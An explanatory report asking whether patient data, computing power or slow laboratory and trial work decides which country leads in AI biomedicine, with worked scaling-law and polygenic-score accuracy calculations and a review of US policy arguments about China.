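# Does Health Data or Computing Power Decide Which Country Leads in AI Biomedicine?

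## The data, the computing power and what a national advantage would be

AI biomedicine is the use of machine learning to predict disease, guide treatment and discover drugs. A machine-learning program, or *model*, adjusts itself to fit examples, so it needs both data and computing power. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union all promote the field, and officials increasingly treat leadership in it as important to economic strength and national security. Analysts disagree about whether leadership comes from health and genetic data, computing power, or laboratories and clinical trials.

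In its *Executive Summary* of April 2025, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a bipartisan commission of the US Congress, predicted a "ChatGPT moment for biotechnology" and warned that if China reaches it first, "no matter how fast we run, we will never catch up". Schuerger, Venkatram and Quinn (2024) called large stores of biological data a limiting factor for medical AI in *China and Medical AI*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both claims use broad terms. "Data" covers at least three materials that differ in who holds them and what a model can do with them, and a country could be "first" in four different senses.

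### Three kinds of biomedical data

A *genome* is a person's complete DNA, about three billion pairs of chemical letters. It helps to predict disease only when researchers also know what happened to the person. This requires *linkage*, which means joining records about the same person from different sources, such as a genome and hospital visits. Biobanks such as UK Biobank and Finland's FinnGen do this at scale, storing biological samples and health information from many people for research. *Polygenic risk score prediction accuracy convergence* (Henches, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used whole-genome sequences from about 125,000 UK Biobank participants and tested predictions on 392,423 FinnGen participants. Statistical and AI methods use genomes linked to health records to estimate who is likely to develop a disease, in principle long before any symptoms.

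Health records without DNA are far more plentiful, because hospitals produce them in the course of treating people. They hold diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and procedures, and sometimes scans and doctors' notes. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Cosmos, a pool of records that the American software company Epic maintains with the hospitals that use its systems. In August 2025 it held records of more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems. Cosmos links a patient's records from different hospitals into a single history, though care received outside those 310 systems is missing. A model can use these histories to forecast a patient's course, for instance whether someone leaving hospital will be readmitted within a month.

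Molecular and cell data come from laboratory experiments and include the sequences and three-dimensional shapes of proteins, records of which genes a cell has switched on, and measurements of how tightly a chemical binds to its target. Models trained on these data predict a protein's shape or propose new molecules. Such design tools make up more than half of the database behind Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Producing the data takes instruments and skilled staff, and a large population does not directly help. Much of the material is also public. Schuerger and colleagues point out that the US-hosted Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures, does not restrict who uses it.

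### Tokens, training compute and scaling laws

A *token* is one unit of a model's training data, such as a word or part of a word for a chatbot. For Comet, the family of models that Waxler and colleagues trained on Cosmos, a token is a piece of a coded medical event. A diagnosis takes one to three tokens. A laboratory result takes two, one for the test and one for which tenth of all results for that test it falls in. Tokens also mark the passage of time. After filtering, the records of 118 million patients came to 115 billion events, or 151 billion tokens.

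During training, the model predicts the next token in a patient's history. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its *parameters*) to make the correct token slightly more likely. To make a forecast, the researchers give the trained model a new patient's history and have it generate many possible futures. If a stroke appears in 6 of 60 simulated futures, the forecast risk is 10%.

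*Training compute* is the total number of additions, multiplications and similar operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines as one such operation. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a rule of thumb for language-type models, which is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens processed, then by six. The largest Comet model has about 1 billion parameters and processed 1.7 trillion tokens (the same records went through it roughly a dozen times), so the rule gives about 1.0 × 10²² FLOP. Waxler and colleagues, using a fuller formula, report about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP.

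Because of this multiplication, a country cannot count data and computing power as separate advantages. More data takes more computing power to process, and training a bigger model on too little data wastes computing power.

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as model size, data and training compute grow. The returns usually diminish, as they do in opinion polls. A pollster who asks 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Asking 4,000 brings it down to about 1.5, and 16,000 to about 0.8. Each fourfold increase halves the error, so each further point of accuracy takes more interviews than the last. Some error also remains however many people the pollster interviews, because some of them change their minds before election day.

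Waxler and colleagues fitted their own scaling law by training models of ten sizes, from 2 million to 1 billion parameters, at four fixed compute budgets and finding which combination of model size and number of tokens gave the lowest error at each. The best model size and the best number of tokens both grew roughly as the square root of compute, so with four times the compute, it is best to train a model about twice as big on about twice as many tokens. *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models* (2025), a study of a much smaller hospital dataset, found that accuracy stopped improving beyond 28 million parameters because there was too little data.

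Larger AI models are not always better, and the advantage of size seems less consistent in molecular biology. Epoch AI estimates that the top protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, used about ten times as much computing power in training as specialised models such as the structure predictor AlphaFold. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes several areas of molecular biology in which smaller or more targeted systems matched or beat larger general ones.

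### How researchers predict disease from genes

Genetic prediction starts with a *genome-wide association study* (GWAS). Researchers take DNA from many people, some with a disease and some without, and test millions of genetic variants (places where people's DNA letters differ) one at a time to see which are more common among the ill. *Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS)*, a guide from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, dates the first such study to 2005. Early studies had several thousand participants, and current ones have up to hundreds of thousands. The method finds correlations, so a variant it picks out may have no effect on the disease itself and only lie near one that does.

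Sample size matters because most common diseases involve a very large number of variants, each with a tiny effect. One heart-disease GWAS in the collection assembled by Henches and colleagues had 181,522 patients and 984,168 healthy controls, nearly 1.2 million people. But its *effective sample size*, the size of a study with equal numbers of patients and controls and the same statistical power, was 613,021. Adding healthy people to a study helps less and less once they greatly outnumber the patients, so a country with a billion genomes and poor medical records would gain much less than one might expect from the number of genomes.

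A *polygenic score* is the sum of the variants a person carries, each weighted by the strength of its association in the GWAS. The score ranks people by inherited risk but does not give their chance of falling ill by a certain age. NHGRI's *Polygenic risk scores*, last updated in August 2020, illustrates this with a 22-year-old and a 98-year-old who have the same high score for heart disease but very different lifetime risks.

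Scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the GWAS participants. In 2020, according to NHGRI, 78% of participants in genomic studies were of European ancestry and 10% were Asian. A country that studies its own population can therefore expect more accurate scores for its patients than those developed abroad.

*Heritability*, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that genetic differences account for, limits how well any polygenic score can predict that trait. Researchers have traditionally estimated it by comparing identical with fraternal twins. A heritability of 0.7 means that 70% of the differences among people in that population go with genetic differences, not that genes cause 70% of any one person's trait, as MedlinePlus, the US government's health information site for patients, explains. Henches and colleagues used twin estimates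 of 0.72 for type 2 diabetes and 0.27 for breast cancer, so even a perfect polygenic score for breast cancer would leave most of the differences in risk unexplained. The practical cap is lower still, since most studies measure only some of the variants. This cap limits how far ahead any one country can get.

Researchers can build a good genetic risk score without knowing which genes are responsible. Álvarez-Castro (2026), in *Genes, environments, and traits*, complains that prediction has drawn resources away from the search for causes. This matters for drug development because a drug needs a target in the body, and ranking people by risk does not identify one.

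### Two measures of accuracy

For traits measured on a scale, such as height or blood pressure, the usual measure of a score's accuracy is *R²*, the share of the variance among people that the score explains. An R² of 0 means that the score predicts no better than giving everyone the average, and 1 means that its predictions are exact. The R² of a purely genetic score can't exceed the trait's heritability.

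For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers mostly use the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Waxler and colleagues predicted readmission within 30 days for 10,000 patients leaving hospital. Their largest model scored 0.770 and the best model trained only for that task scored 0.717, which means they ranked 77 and about 72 out of 100 such pairs correctly.

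AUC depends only on ranking, so for rare outcomes it can look respectable even when most of the people a model flags are false alarms. Waxler and colleagues encountered this with six diseases that fewer than 1.5% of patients developed within two years. Their largest model beat the specialised models on only one of the six by AUC, but on all six by a measure that penalises false alarms more heavily. The AUCs that Henches and colleagues report come from genes alone, without age, sex or smoking, so comparing them with an AUC from full medical records can't show which kind of data is better.

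### Four meanings of national advantage

The most literal meaning of a national advantage is better predictions for a country's own patients. R² or AUC measures this directly if the tests use that country's patients and the same definition of the disease. A small country with excellent data linkage could lead only in this sense.

A country might instead lead by having better models. By Epoch AI's count, the United States and China together produce most of the world's biological AI models, but a count measures activity, not quality. Shared tests are more informative. For general-purpose AI, Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Comparable national rankings for biomedical models are harder to find. NBC DFW reported in June 2025 that a Harvard index put the United States narrowly ahead of China in biotechnology,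 but composite indices like this are not much help because a single score doesn't show in what sense a country is ahead.

New drugs are the most tangible advantage a country can gain, and which country leads in them depends heavily on what one counts. *China to the fore in global pharma's hunt for new drugs* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, credits Chinese companies with 827, or 47.4%, of the innovative drug candidates that entered their first human trials worldwide in 2025. Two American sources, *China's Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, and NSCEB's *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025), give a more mixed picture.

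| Measure | Year | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International patent publications, biotechnology and pharmaceuticals | 2025 | 7,431 | 4,595 | ITIF |
| Clinical trials listed in the WHO registry platform | 2024 | about 6,000 | over 7,100 | NSCEB |
| Share of trials of the most innovative drugs | 2025 | 33% | 30% | ITIF |
| New drugs developed | 2024 | 1,440 | over 1,250 | ITIF |
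| Share of world pharmaceutical sales | 2023 | 53% | 7.5% | ITIF |

China does best on measures of early activity and worst on sales. Today's sales come from drugs discovered years ago, and a country's share of sales depends as much on what it pays for medicines as on what its firms invent. ITIF and NSCEB both argue for more American support for the industry, which gives them a reason to stress how fast China is rising. None of the figures isolates the effect of AI. According to ITIF, Chinese regulators cut the wait for permission to start human trials from 501 days to 87, and that alone could explain much of the growth in trials.

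The last meaning of national advantage is the power to deny these things to others. NSCEB illustrates it with a fictional crisis over Taiwan in which Beijing withholds a Chinese cancer cure from American patients. In the story, the United States has had the drug for years but cannot make it, so China's leverage comes from the supply chain rather than from a model or dataset. The relevant measures are dependence and the time it would take to find a replacement. In a 2024 industry survey that NSCEB cites, 79% of US biopharmaceutical companies relied on Chinese firms for at least some of their manufacturing. A state can also withhold data. Schuerger and colleagues found in 2024 that researchers in China could use the world's open databases while Chinese law kept foreign researchers out of China's.

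### When an advantage is decisive

A lead is *decisive* if rivals cannot match it by other means in the period that matters. A country short of patient data might make up for it with more computing power, public datasets or faster trials, or it might buy the resulting drugs. The German company Bayer did the last of these in 2026, when it licensed an experimental cancer drug from China's Hansoh Pharma for $150 million upfront and up to $3.1 billion more. Hansoh found the drug and will earn the money, but Bayer holds the rights everywhere outside China. This kind of lead is profitable, but it would become decisive only if the seller or its government could refuse to deal and nobody else had anything comparable.

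The period matters just as much. In NSCEB's Taiwan story, it is the length of a crisis, so a factory that takes three years to build would not help. Over a decade, the same shortage might be a nuisance. "We will never catch up" has no time limit, which makes it very hard to prove, and China's own record counts against it. By ITIF's figures, Chinese companies ran nearly a third of the world's trials of the most innovative drugs in 2025, up from 5% a decade earlier. AI could be different, because a leader's models might help to build better ones and widen the gap. Anyone who makes the claim has to show that this is happening, and in which of the four senses.

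## Three views of what decides the lead

People who expect one country to pull ahead in AI biomedicine disagree about which ingredient is in shortest supply. Hardly any of them think one ingredient is enough, but while one is scarce, having more of the others achieves little. Economists call the scarce ingredient the *binding constraint*. The candidates are data, computing power, and the slow practical work of experiments, trials and approvals.

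All three views came up on 4 August 2021 at a U.S. Senate Intelligence Committee hearing on Chinese espionage and influence. Marco Rubio, the committee's vice chairman, asked Anna Puglisi, then at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, why China wanted Americans' DNA. She said China had "amassed the largest genomic holdings of anywhere in the world", and that such data gave it an advantage in working out what genes do. Senator Richard Burr asked Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, which technologies the United States should protect better. Pottinger put semiconductors first, because synthetic biology, machine learning and much else are "built on advanced semiconductors". Puglisi later told Senator Martin Heinrich that China increasingly sought know-how from experts abroad, such as how to do quality control and "move technology out of the lab".

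Five years on, each of these answers has grown into a longer argument with its own advocates.

### Data decides

The idea of a race for genetic data predates the hearing. In December 2018 Eleonore Pauwels, in *How China is pulling ahead on AI and biotech*, described China and Silicon Valley as competing for "proprietary access to the genetic data of entire populations". She noted that China had committed $9.2 billion over 15 years to precision medicine (treatment tailored to a patient's genes and circumstances), while the comparable American programme had $1.5 billion over ten. China's commitment was about four times as large per year.

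American counterintelligence officials present the race as a security threat. Their main public statement is the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's five-page fact sheet, *China's Collection of Genomic and Other Healthcare Data from America* (February 2021). The Center wrote that Beijing regards health and genetic data as "a strategic commodity", and it listed how Chinese firms had obtained such data from the United States. They bought American companies, as when the genomics firm BGI acquired Complete Genomics in 2013. They offered hospitals and universities cheap sequencing, and by February 2020 BGI was advertising a whole genome for $100. Hackers also stole data on 78.8 million people from the health insurer Anthem in 2015, and American prosecutors later charged two people based in China.

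The Center added two points that advocates of the data view have repeated ever since: Chinese companies cannot refuse their government's requests for data, and China severely restricts foreign access to Chinese data. The Center argued that this could eventually let Chinese firms overtake American ones and leave American patients dependent on Chinese cures. It gave much stronger evidence of how China got American data than of how China used it, and named no drug or AI model developed from American records.

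Puglisi's answer to Rubio is also hard to check, because she gave no figure for China's holdings. Her written statement to the committee, *Testimony before the SSCI* (Puglisi, 2021), does not include the claim. There she argued more narrowly that Chinese scientists and businesspeople must hand over data when the state asks, whatever their personal views.

In May 2024 Schuerger and colleagues, also at Georgetown, described a cycle that might increase a data lead. Hospitals that use medical AI generate more data, which developers use to build the next version. They wrote that American companies have to strike deals with separate hospitals or research institutions to get patient records, and that these records often follow different standards. But they also wrote that it remained to be seen whether China's policies would succeed.

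The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) brought the case for data to Congress. One of its commissioners, Alexander Titus, called access to biological data "a critical strategic advantage" in NSCEB's *Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* (2024). NSCEB's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, a chapter of the commission's April 2025 final report, says that one-way access to data gives China "an asymmetric advantage". The next month, Senator Todd Young, who chairs the commission, said in CBN News' *Alarm Sounded* that China has the data "because they don't have the same privacy laws that we do".

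*AI-Ready Biodata Is America's Next Strategic Infrastructure* (Holko, Wilbanks and Howell, March 2026) states the claim that data decides the lead most exactly. It says that computing power, talent and capital are all necessary, "but biodata is the binding constraint".

With the gaps filled in, the case for data runs like this:

1. Medical AI improves with more and better biological data, and a shortage of data now holds it back more than a shortage of chips, money or talent.
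2. Nobody can buy data on a whole population the way they buy chips, because the data sit in hospitals, biobanks and companies that often will not or may not part with them.
3. A government that can order hospitals and companies to share will collect more than a government that has to persuade them.
4. China closes its data to foreigners while using the open data of other countries, so its researchers can train models on both and foreign researchers on only one.
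5. The lead feeds on itself, since better products reach more patients and bring in more data, and latecomers never catch up.

The third premise troubles democracies most. Nadège Rolland wrote in *Under the Microscope*, a collection of essays she edited in December 2024, that "ethical asymmetries" could help China move towards scientific leadership. Puglisi's essay in the same collection supports the fifth premise. She argued that a country that neglects a young industry may find that others control an ingredient or dataset it needs, and that it can't recover.

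The second premise holds better for Chinese data than for American data, which the advocates' own history shows being sold. The genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt with its customers' genomes among the assets it might sell. The Strauss Center's *The National Security Risks of Selling Americans’ Genomic Data* (2025) quotes the Center's director, Adam Klein, telling senators in June 2025 that "Data is not just another commodity". He worried that a foreign adversary could buy it. Advocates see this difference between Chinese and American data as the problem.

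Holko and colleagues also concede that China's data have grown faster than its ability to manage them, that its data sources follow inconsistent standards, and that its own rules on genetic data hinder international research. They attribute China's edge to coordination as much as to scale, because the state plans data collection, model training and industrial production together.

American advocates want to build up the country's biological data without copying China. The commission's chapter recommends that Congress create a single point of access to existing biological data, set standards so that AI developers can use the data, sequence the plants, animals and microbes of public lands, and fund a network of automated laboratories. None of these measures would order a hospital to hand over its records. Bills on the first two have followed. *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Ensure American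 Leadership in AI and Biotech* (Senator Todd Young's office, 2026) announced one on data standards in March 2026. *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (NSCEB, 2026) announced the other, the Web of Biological Data Act, on 11 June. A national laboratory would run a pilot of the access point within two years and the full version within five, according to *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (Senator Todd Young's office, 2026). Advocates hope that money and common standards can do for a democracy what compulsion does for China. That hope fits poorly with the fear that a country that falls behind on data can never recover.

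The people who hold this view did not all reach it independently. Young chairs the commission and sponsors the bills, Holko has advised the commission, and Schuerger and Puglisi wrote a chapter together for Rolland's collection.

### Computing power decides

Advocates of computing power usually start from AI in general and treat medicine as one of the fields it will transform. In September 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a plan for data centres drawing 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. "Everything starts with compute," said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key" to OpenAI's revenue growth* quotes a blog post in which he suggested that with 10 gigawatts AI might "figure out how to cure cancer" or provide a tutor for every student on earth. He wrote that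 with too little computing power, people will have to choose between the two. He does not mention patients' data in that passage.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has made the argument about nations. His October 2024 essay raised the prospect of large advances in biology and neuroscience, according to the blogger madplay's *Dario Amodei’s 《The Adolescence of Technology》*. In a longer essay in January 2026, he predicted that AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything", Semafor reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. He also argued that democracies must outpace autocracies, partly by keeping advanced chips from China.

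Applied to biomedicine, their argument has these steps:

1. General-purpose models, which learn largely from text and not from any one country's patient records, now do much of the work in biomedical research and will soon do it better than human experts.
2. These models improve predictably as developers spend more training compute on them.
3. A capable enough model gets more out of public data and small samples, so it makes up for the lack of a national pool of records.
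4. Advanced chips come from very few suppliers, so governments can count them and deny them to a rival.
5. The lead feeds on itself, because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI.

For the second step, Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who posted notes on the January essay, quotes Amodei's claim that there has been "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" despite swings in public mood. But Lockwood writes that scaling laws are jagged up close and smooth only from a distance, and that people have reinterpreted them much as they reinterpreted Moore's law (the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) so that it would still hold. If he is right, a country that doubles its computing power can expect better models eventually, but not necessarily from its next training run.

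Pottinger supplied the evidence for the fourth step in 2021, when he told the senators that Taiwan made most of the world's most advanced chips and that China had spent well over $100 billion on subsidies without matching them. He regards this advantage as temporary, and wanted Washington to use its controls "even more sharply now before we lose them". *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Chips To China Is Like Selling Nukes* (Mishra, 2026) reports that Amodei also considers the American lead in chips fleeting, though decisive.

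The fifth step could make a temporary lead permanent. Amodei wrote that the current generation of AI may be only one to two years from building the next on its own. If that happened while one country still held most of the chips, that country could gain an advantage that outlasted its lead in chips.

The third step is the weakest, and neither man states it in these remarks. Without it, a country could have the best general-purpose models in the world and still predict heart disease badly, because the models had not been trained on data from enough patients. Advocates of data would say this will happen. Both men also have a commercial stake in the argument. Altman was explaining why investors should pay for OpenAI's data centres, and Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers who want the same chips.

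### Neither decides

Those who argue that laboratories, trials and skilled people decide the lead each name a different slow step, but their basic point is that speeding up one stage does not shorten the others. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a drug takes four years of laboratory work and six years of trials. An AI model that halved the laboratory work would cut the total from ten years to eight, and one that reduced it to no time at all would still leave six years of trials. A country that had no AI but halved the length of its trials would get the drug in seven years, sooner than a country whose model halved the laboratory work. The same arithmetic applies to any process in which AI speeds up only one stage.

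Regulation is the step politicians name most readily. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman and a member of the biotechnology commission, complained in NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Urges Swift Action* that "American ingenuity is stifled by outdated regulations". In 2018, Pauwels listed receptive regulators among China's advantages, along with its data, skill in precision manufacturing and low labour costs. China has since sped up its approval of human trials, as ITIF's figures showed, and that kind of change doesn't require a better AI model.

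Other steps depend on things that take years to build. Developers usually test a drug in animals before giving it to people, and for some diseases, especially those of the brain, they need monkeys. Rowan Pierson, in a chapter that Rolland summarises, found that American research on primates had stagnated for nearly two decades while China was expanding its own with state support, and warned that this could give China a chokepoint over American drug development. NSCEB has a similar worry about laboratories, saying that high costs keep many researchers out of the automated ones that produce data in bulk. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* reports that the commission also wants public money for pilot factories, where companies learn to make a product at scale, and for training people to work in them.

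Puglisi considers skilled people the hardest to replace. Under a policy she calls "serve in place", China seeks out experts who live abroad and don't intend to return, and asks them to fill particular gaps in its knowledge. She adds in her written testimony that Xi Jinping has called human capital the "first resource". China's planners would have less reason to seek these experts' help if they thought that data or chips alone were enough.

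Assembled from these pieces, the argument is:

1. A model's idea for a treatment is a guess until someone tests it in cells, in animals and then in people, and the testing takes most of the time.
2. Regulators and hospitals set the pace of testing, and governments can change that pace.
3. Testing and manufacturing need laboratories, animals, factories and experienced staff, which a country can't acquire as quickly as it can copy a dataset or license a model.
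4. The country with the fastest route from an idea to an approved treatment will therefore lead, whichever country trained the model.

None of the people quoted here denies that data or computing power matters. Khanna belongs to the commission that wants to treat data as a strategic resource, and CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report* describes data and research facilities together as crucial to innovation. Puglisi's 2024 essay lists high-performance computing, genomic data and access to animals for research among the "strategic resources" that biotechnology leadership depends on, and these examples come from all three camps. The fourth step is therefore a conclusion that a reader can draw from these people's evidence, but it is stronger than the conclusions most of them have drawn.

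### The points in dispute

The three arguments collide on four questions of fact.

| Question | Data decides | Computing power decides | Neither decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does extra data still improve predictions? | Enough to separate a huge pool from a merely large one | Less and less, and better models make up the difference | Perhaps a lot, but better predictions still queue for trials |
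| What limits the models now? | Too little good, linked data | Too little training compute | Too few experiments to check and correct them |
| Can a state pool its hospitals' data by order? | Yes, and China gains from doing so | Perhaps, but it matters little | Perhaps, but skilled people must still make the records usable |
| Does a lead last? | Yes, because data bring in more data | Only while rivals lack chips, unless AI starts to build AI | As long as rivals take to reform their trials and train their staff |

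On the first question, we need to compare large pools of patients, because China, the United States and several European countries can all assemble them. A national advantage therefore depends on how much accuracy improves beyond the size that several of them can already reach. If accuracy has nearly levelled off at that size, China's population of 1.4 billion gives it a much smaller advantage than the number suggests.

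Researchers can test the second question fairly directly, at least for models trained on patient records, by increasing the data and the computing power separately and seeing which change reduces the error more. The answer may differ between patient records, molecules and text, so each camp could be right about a different part of biomedicine. It is harder to test whether laboratory experiments are the real limit, because researchers would have to follow a model's suggestions through the laboratory and into the clinic.

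The dispute over pooling depends on what governments can do in practice, and Young's contrast between the two countries looks too simple on this point. American privacy law does limit hospitals and health insurers. But Sherman (2026), in *The US AI health data collision*, points out that many other American companies have far more freedom to use the same kinds of data for AI, and that companies own many of the most advanced health and genetic datasets. An American developer may therefore face fewer legal barriers than Young suggests but still lack data that a competitor owns. Chinese law gives the state more power over data, but Holko and colleagues' account of strained management and mismatched standards suggests that an order to share data doesn't by itself produce records that a model can learn from.

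The camps also disagree about what would make a lead permanent. PharmaVoice quotes the commission's April 2025 warning that the United States must act within three years or risk "a setback from which we may never recover", which puts the deadline in spring 2028. The commission fears that China's accumulated advantage in biotechnology will become too large to overcome. Amodei's deadline is shorter and depends on how soon AI can build its successor. Pottinger expected China to keep working towards its own chips, and if it succeeds before then, the compute lead will have been temporary.

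## How much genetic prediction improves as cohorts grow

Several countries already have DNA and health records for about half a million people. UK Biobank holds whole genomes from 490,640 volunteers, according to *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants*. A single test in 2025 used data from 392,423 FinnGen participants, and a Taiwanese project has recruited 565,390 people. China's population could give it a lead in genetic prediction only if predictions keep getting much better as cohorts grow beyond half a million people.

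### Why accuracy approaches a ceiling

A GWAS has to detect effects that are tiny compared with the ordinary differences between people. Suppose one common variant adds a millimetre to a person's height. Adults of the same sex typically differ from the average by 6 or 7 centimetres, so a study of 1,000 people would estimate the variant's effect with an error of about 3 millimetres, which is too large to detect it. With a million people, the other differences average out and the error falls to about a tenth of a millimetre.

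A polygenic score adds up thousands or millions of estimated genetic effects, along with their errors. As the GWAS grows, the errors shrink towards zero and the score approaches the sum of the true effects, which is the most accurate it can be.

Daetwyler, Villanueva and Woolliams (2008), in *Accuracy of Predicting the Genetic Risk of Disease Using a Genome-Wide Approach*, turned this into a formula. It gives the correlation between people's true genetic values and their predicted ones. Squaring that correlation and multiplying by the heritability gives the standard approximation for how well a score predicts the trait itself:

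R² = h² × Nh² / (Nh² + M)

- R² is the score's accuracy in people who were not in the GWAS.
- N is the number of people in the GWAS.
- h² is the share of the variance that the variants in the study account for, usually less than the heritability from twin studies.
- M is the number of independent effects that the study has to estimate. Neighbouring variants tend to pass together from parent to child, so millions of variants behave like a much smaller number of independent ones.

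The fraction is the genetic signal's share of the combined variance of signal and noise. If the trait has a variance of 1, the true genetic signal has a variance of h². Each of the M estimates adds an error with a variance of about 1/N, so together they add M/N. The signal's share is therefore h²/(h² + M/N), and multiplying top and bottom by N gives the fraction in the formula.

With M set at 60,000, a round working assumption for people of European ancestry, the formula gives these values of R²:

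| Heritability captured (h²) | 500,000 people | 5 million people | 50 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.089 | 0.099 |

For the strongly heritable trait, a country with 5 million participants has a modest edge in accuracy over one with 500,000, and growing to 50 million adds almost nothing. For the weakly heritable trait, going from 500,000 to 5 million nearly doubles the accuracy, but the score still explains less than a tenth of the differences between people.

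The formula implies that a GWAS reaches half of its ceiling when N equals M/h², which is 120,000 people for the first trait and 600,000 for the second. Reaching 90% takes nine times as many people, or about 1.1 million and 5.4 million. A larger M would raise these numbers in proportion without changing the ceiling.

Daetwyler and colleagues tested the formula on simulated populations, and for traits on a continuous scale it came within about 4% of the simulated accuracy. But the simulations shared the formula's assumptions that genetic effects add up and that the people receiving predictions come from the same population as the GWAS. Real diseases are more complicated, and when Henches and colleagues tried a more elaborate model of the same kind on real data, its forecasts differed substantially from the accuracy they measured in Finland. The formula describes the shape of the curve well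 but is a poor guide to where a particular disease falls on it.

### Why diseases need larger cohorts

Everyone in a cohort has a height, but few people have a disease that affects 1% of the population, so the relevant number for the disease is the effective sample size. Henches and colleagues calculate this as 4/(1/cases + 1/controls), where cases are people with the disease and controls are people without it. A cohort of 500,000 has 5,000 cases and 495,000 controls, for an effective sample size of about 19,800. A cohort of 10 million has 100,000 cases and an effective sample size of about 396,000.

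These numbers need to be converted before they go into the formula for R². Geneticists usually model a disease as a hidden scale of risk, called *liability*, on which people fall ill once they pass a threshold. Zhu, Simons and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic architectures of brain-related traits are shaped by strong selective constraints*, give a conversion from a study of patients and controls to the equivalent study of liability. For a disease affecting 1% of people, it multiplies the effective sample size by about 1.8. The team tested the conversion by applying various cut-offs to cholesterol readings to create an artificial yes-or-no disease. It correctly predicted how much statistical strength the GWAS lost, except for variants with unusually large effects.

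The table uses that conversion with h² = 0.5 and M = 60,000. For the two diseases, R² is the share of variance in liability that the score explains.

| Trait or disease | Cohort of 500,000 | Cohort of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Trait with a value for everyone | R² 0.40 | R² 0.49 |
| Disease affecting 1% | effective size 19,800, R² 0.12 | effective size 396,000, R² 0.43 |
| Disease affecting 0.1% | effective size 2,000, R² 0.02 | effective size 40,000, R² 0.24 |

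The case for pooling is much stronger for the 1% disease than for height. Henches and colleagues' approximation for converting heritability into AUC gives about 0.75 for the smaller cohort and 0.92 for the larger one. These figures are generous because common variants often capture much less than half of the variance. At h² = 0.1, R² would be about 0.006 for the smaller cohort and 0.054 for the larger one. That is a nearly tenfold improvement, but neither score would be much use to a doctor.

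Nearly all of the benefit comes from the patients, however. The larger cohort has 100,000 patients and 9.9 million controls. A study with the same number of patients but only 400,000 controls has an effective sample size of 320,000, about four-fifths of the larger cohort's, with a twentieth as many people. Hospitals in several countries can put such a study together even if none of those countries has a national cohort of 10 million. The largest heart-disease GWAS that Henches and colleagues used combined existing studies in this way.

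A big country's natural advantage is therefore in less common diseases. Finland has about 5.6 million people, so a disease that affects one person in a thousand has about 5,600 patients there. China would have about 1.4 million patients, but it would still have to find them, diagnose them in the same way and read their DNA. Smaller countries can partly make up for having fewer patients by pooling their data.

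### What happened as real studies grew

Henches and colleagues measured how much extra data has improved genetic prediction so far. They first looked at the accuracy that papers had reported for six diseases between 2006 and 2023, and found the results inconsistent. For coronary artery disease, the most common kind of heart disease, accuracy showed no trend, although effective sample sizes ranged from 4,522 to 184,305. The papers had defined the disease differently, tested different kinds of people and built their scores by different methods.

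The researchers rebuilt the scores from 35 GWAS, 30 already published and five they ran in UK Biobank. They processed all 35 with LDpred2, a program that adjusts each variant's estimated effect for nearby variants and for noise. All the scores used the same list of about 1 million common variants. They tested the scores on FinnGen participants and on 16,000 people in UK Biobank whose ancestry was not mainly European (Ashkenazi, Iranian, Indian, Chinese, Caribbean and Nigerian). They excluded GWAS that might include people from the test groups, because they had found that even a small overlap makes a score look better than it is.

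Accuracy rose steeply over the first few studies of each disease and then much more slowly. The table shows those trends alongside a separate estimate of how far current scores fall short of the best that the usual set of variants could achieve.

| Disease | Effective sample sizes | Accuracy as studies grew | Room left with the usual variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 18,182 to 613,021 | Flattened | Little |
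| Breast cancer | 18,182 to 245,620 | Flattened | Little |
| Obesity | 20,000 to 795,640 | Flattened | Little |
| Type 2 diabetes | 22,839 to 272,026 | Flattened | Sizeable |
| Asthma | 3,636 to 215,851 | Rose unevenly | Sizeable |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1,489 to 242,124 | Flat at the end in Finland, still rising in the other group | Little |

For type 2 diabetes, gains in prediction have flattened as cohorts have grown, though there is still room for improvement. Henches and colleagues expect slow, continuing gains for diabetes and asthma, but only from very large studies, so a pool of tens of millions of people would help. For Alzheimer's disease, the largest GWAS had about five times the effective sample size of earlier ones but brought almost no improvement in prediction among the Finns. It counted some people as cases because their parents had the disease, which made the study larger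 but less precise.

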